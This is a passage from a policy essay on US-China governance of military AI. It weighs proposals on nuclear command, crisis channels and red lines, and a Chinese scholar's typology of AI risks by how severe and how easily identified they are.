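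In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, four participants discuss which dangers the United States and China should tackle first. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes a model in which a crisis begins with either a technical failure or a government's use of an AI system. She lists four such uses: disrupting or destroying the other side's systems, in each case on purpose or by accident. They cannot be ranked by risk, meaning probability multiplied by seriousness, because nobody can estimate the probabilities. She suggests counting the foreseeable scenarios or starting with the technologies closest to military use.

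Under Sisson's model, tracking a launcher would not count as the start of a crisis, because it doesn't disrupt or destroy anything. This gap matters for China because a satellite network that had secretly located most of its missiles might be the most dangerous AI system of all, yet it would not fit any of Sisson's four uses until someone fired.

Sun's reply leaves the same gap, which is more surprising from a Chinese participant. He says nuclear command and the choice of human targets need strict human control or supervision, but some surveillance systems could gradually operate without constant human involvement because they do not directly cause deaths. This is sensible for a satellite that watches shipping, but applying it to the search for launchers would permit the automated tracking that many of his colleagues fear.

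Kahl's proposal, the closest to Chinese concerns, would add to the Lima promise a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. The pledge would address the cyberattack that the PLA's defence university warned about in 2021, and would also protect American early-warning satellites from some Chinese attacks. But it would not cover interference without AI, and a victim could seldom tell whether AI had been used. It might also allow spying on the network, which is how an attack would begin, because interference normally means disruption.

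Kahl argues that limits on military AI are harder to write than limits on missiles because the same software runs in civilian and military networks, and an observer cannot tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI. He therefore prefers steps that would do no harm if the other side cheated, such as notifying each other of exercises with drone swarms, exchanging methods for testing software, and protecting official channels from fake voices and messages.

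Xiao accepts Sisson's approach but thinks mistrust is the larger obstacle. She describes a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. She proposes agreed red lines and official channels that stay open in a crisis. Sun also wants red lines that rule out certain uses of AI. None of the four lists tracking nuclear forces among those uses.

Qi's proposed crisis channel is narrower and more practical than the general calls for hotlines. Officials would use it only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, not to settle blame. They would send a short standard message giving the time, the sector affected, their confidence about who was responsible, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the anomaly. Such a message might stop a malfunction from looking like an attack on a command network. The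 channel could not help in the few minutes that a missile warning allows, and Beijing would have to let officials reply before its leaders had agreed on a full response, something it has been reluctant to do.

### Which risks rivals can manage together

Qi Haotian (2025) had already offered a theory of why rivals cooperate on some dangers of AI and compete over others. *超越二元论*, an article in the Peking University journal that also published Jia and Wang, sorts risks by how severe the harm is and how easily people can identify the risk, for example by testing software before using it. This gives four kinds of relationship between rivals. Coding errors and data leaks are fairly easy to identify, while effects that emerge slowly, or when several systems interact, are harder to identify.

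| | Easy to identify | Hard to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Joint control, as with nuclear use | Racing and confrontation, as with command software, cyberattack and autonomous weapons |
| Limited harm | Joint development, as with smart factories | Cautious separation, as with AI's energy use |

Qi calls joint control a negative form of cooperation because its aim is to avoid disaster rather than to build something together. Lima is his main example. Rivals compete over command and decision software because neither can judge the other's intentions or ability to manage the risk.

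The scheme fits the diplomatic record quite well, since the two governments have agreed on human control of the launch decision but have no comparable agreement on warning software or cyberattack. But it explains less than it seems to. Qi treats nuclear risk as easy to identify, although his own examples of risks that are hard to identify include decision aids and systems built from many parts, which is what AI in nuclear command would be. Only the launch decision fits easily into his first category. The Lima agreement also has a simpler explanation, that both governments were promising not to do something they had no wish to do.

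Qi allows that rivals may move from racing to joint control if better testing makes a risk easier to identify. This could happen with warning software, since each country would benefit if the other's radars raised fewer false alarms. Sharing test methods, as Kahl proposes, would help.

Tracking is a different problem, because both sides already understand the danger. It threatens China's deterrent and gives the United States an advantage, and better testing would make that advantage more reliable. Qi discusses countries that judge the same risk differently, but not cases where a risk to one country benefits another. Washington would probably want something in return for giving up this advantage, perhaps a limit on Chinese warheads or a Chinese promise not to launch on warning. China has refused to limit its warheads and is building the means to launch on warning.
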